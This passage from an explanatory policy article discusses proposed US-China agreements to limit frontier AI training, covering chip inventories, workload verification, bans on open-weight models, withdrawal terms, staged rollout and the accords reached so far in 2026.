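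### Ordinary users

Plan A would not require a licence for a laptop. Alexander cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, which no government could arrange in secret. If production of consumer devices were on track to double from its current level, Plan A proposes considering limits on production or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

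He expects the rules to raise the price of AI chips by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial bill for verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and the added cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent, which are low costs if the equipment works.

Workload verification isn't ready yet. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it. He says he is no expert, but MIRI's draft also provides for switching off hardware that inspectors can't verify. Users could lose existing models that the agreement allows them to keep, because nobody could prove that the chips weren't training new ones.

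Alexander accepts that Plan A's ban on new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom, but he doubts there would be many to ban, because a company that had spent $10 billion training a model in 2030 might not give it away. Public support is hard to judge. An AP-NORC poll in early October, quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but that doesn't mean they would give up a model they use at work.

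### Distrust between Washington and Beijing

The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China knows it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, and would benefit from slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. MIRI's drafters agree that their treaty would give up the American lead, but they would accept that because they think the race could end in human extinction. A reader who finds extinction unlikely has much less reason to accept giving up the lead.

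Plan A's supporters call the deal "trustless", meaning that neither country could cheat even if it wanted to. That claim depends on tools that are still being developed, and on finding the old chips. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that how to prove a data centre runs only permitted inference is similarly unsettled. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves open how either country would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies.

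The choice of scope could cause distrust. An agreement that capped new chips but exempted existing ones would preserve the American lead in computing power, and China could object much as Pakistan did to a ban on producing new bomb material. Counting the existing chips would let China negotiate over a known number, though the imbalance would remain.

Countries also want to be able to leave an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He is concerned that a country outside the agreement could suddenly catch up. The notice period seems to offer less protection if the party leaving is a major power with its old chips still installed, because it could restart large training runs the day the four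 months ended without building anything first.

### Starting small and adding coverage later

A full agreement would take time to negotiate and to install equipment for, so several designs come in stages. MIRI's draft includes a version that builds up gradually from present conditions, and its search for existing chips begins with the largest clusters. Plan A would first check that monitored data centres only run permitted models, and add checks on training later. This order is attractive because, as *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains, it is arguably easier to show that no training is happening than to show that a training run obeys a limit.

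The drawback is that developers couldn't train anything on the monitored chips during that stage. Lui thinks inference checks have some use, but warns against putting most of the available effort into them. It is also hard to call this a small first step, because existing models would have to be registered at the start. Without a list of permitted models, a Verifier can't check that a data centre runs only those models.

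Limits could also loosen in stages. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify when it was safe to raise the training limit. This would give the parties time to agree on what "safe" means. Monitoring would also have to continue after the first limit ended, and old chips would stay in the inventory for the next limit.

The case against delay is that the number of chips to be found later keeps growing. Suppose a Verifier could start a search at the end of 2026 that missed 1.5 percent of existing chips. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, 750,000 would stay hidden. If the Verifier waited two years for better tools and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have to miss only 0.24 percent to leave the same number hidden. A sixfold improvement in two years may be possible, but owners would also have two more years to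 prepare.

Delay does more harm with models than with chips, since nobody can recall weights that have spread. Alexander wrote in 2026 that, on current trends, open-weight models would be as capable as Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A rule on releases that took effect only in an agreement's second year could come too late for those models. An agreement can leave security features on chips to a later stage without the same harm, as long as inspectors know where the chips are.

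Some preparation for verification doesn't require a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research and changes in national policy now could make later verification cheaper and less of a security risk. Governments could fund this work even while they disagree about what an agreement should limit.

### What governments have agreed so far

Fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The summit produced the incident channel and the promise of further talks described at the start. Incidents involve systems already in use, so the channel loosely covers existing AI, but reporting accidents doesn't involve counting chips, registering models or giving either country a right to inspect. China has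 also been pursuing a wider forum, and Semafor noted in July that the country's top diplomat had spoken of speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could look at models a company already runs, but those terms don't require an inventory of existing chips or weights, or give a foreign government anything to check.

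Some people who are unsure whether to slow AI at all still support research on verification. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up the development of verification technology and keep open the option of international cooperation. They chose steps that would have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turned out not to be dangerous.

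The official rules that cover existing systems are ordinary laws and regulations, such as the EU's AI Act and the US Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres. They weren't written to let rival governments check each other.
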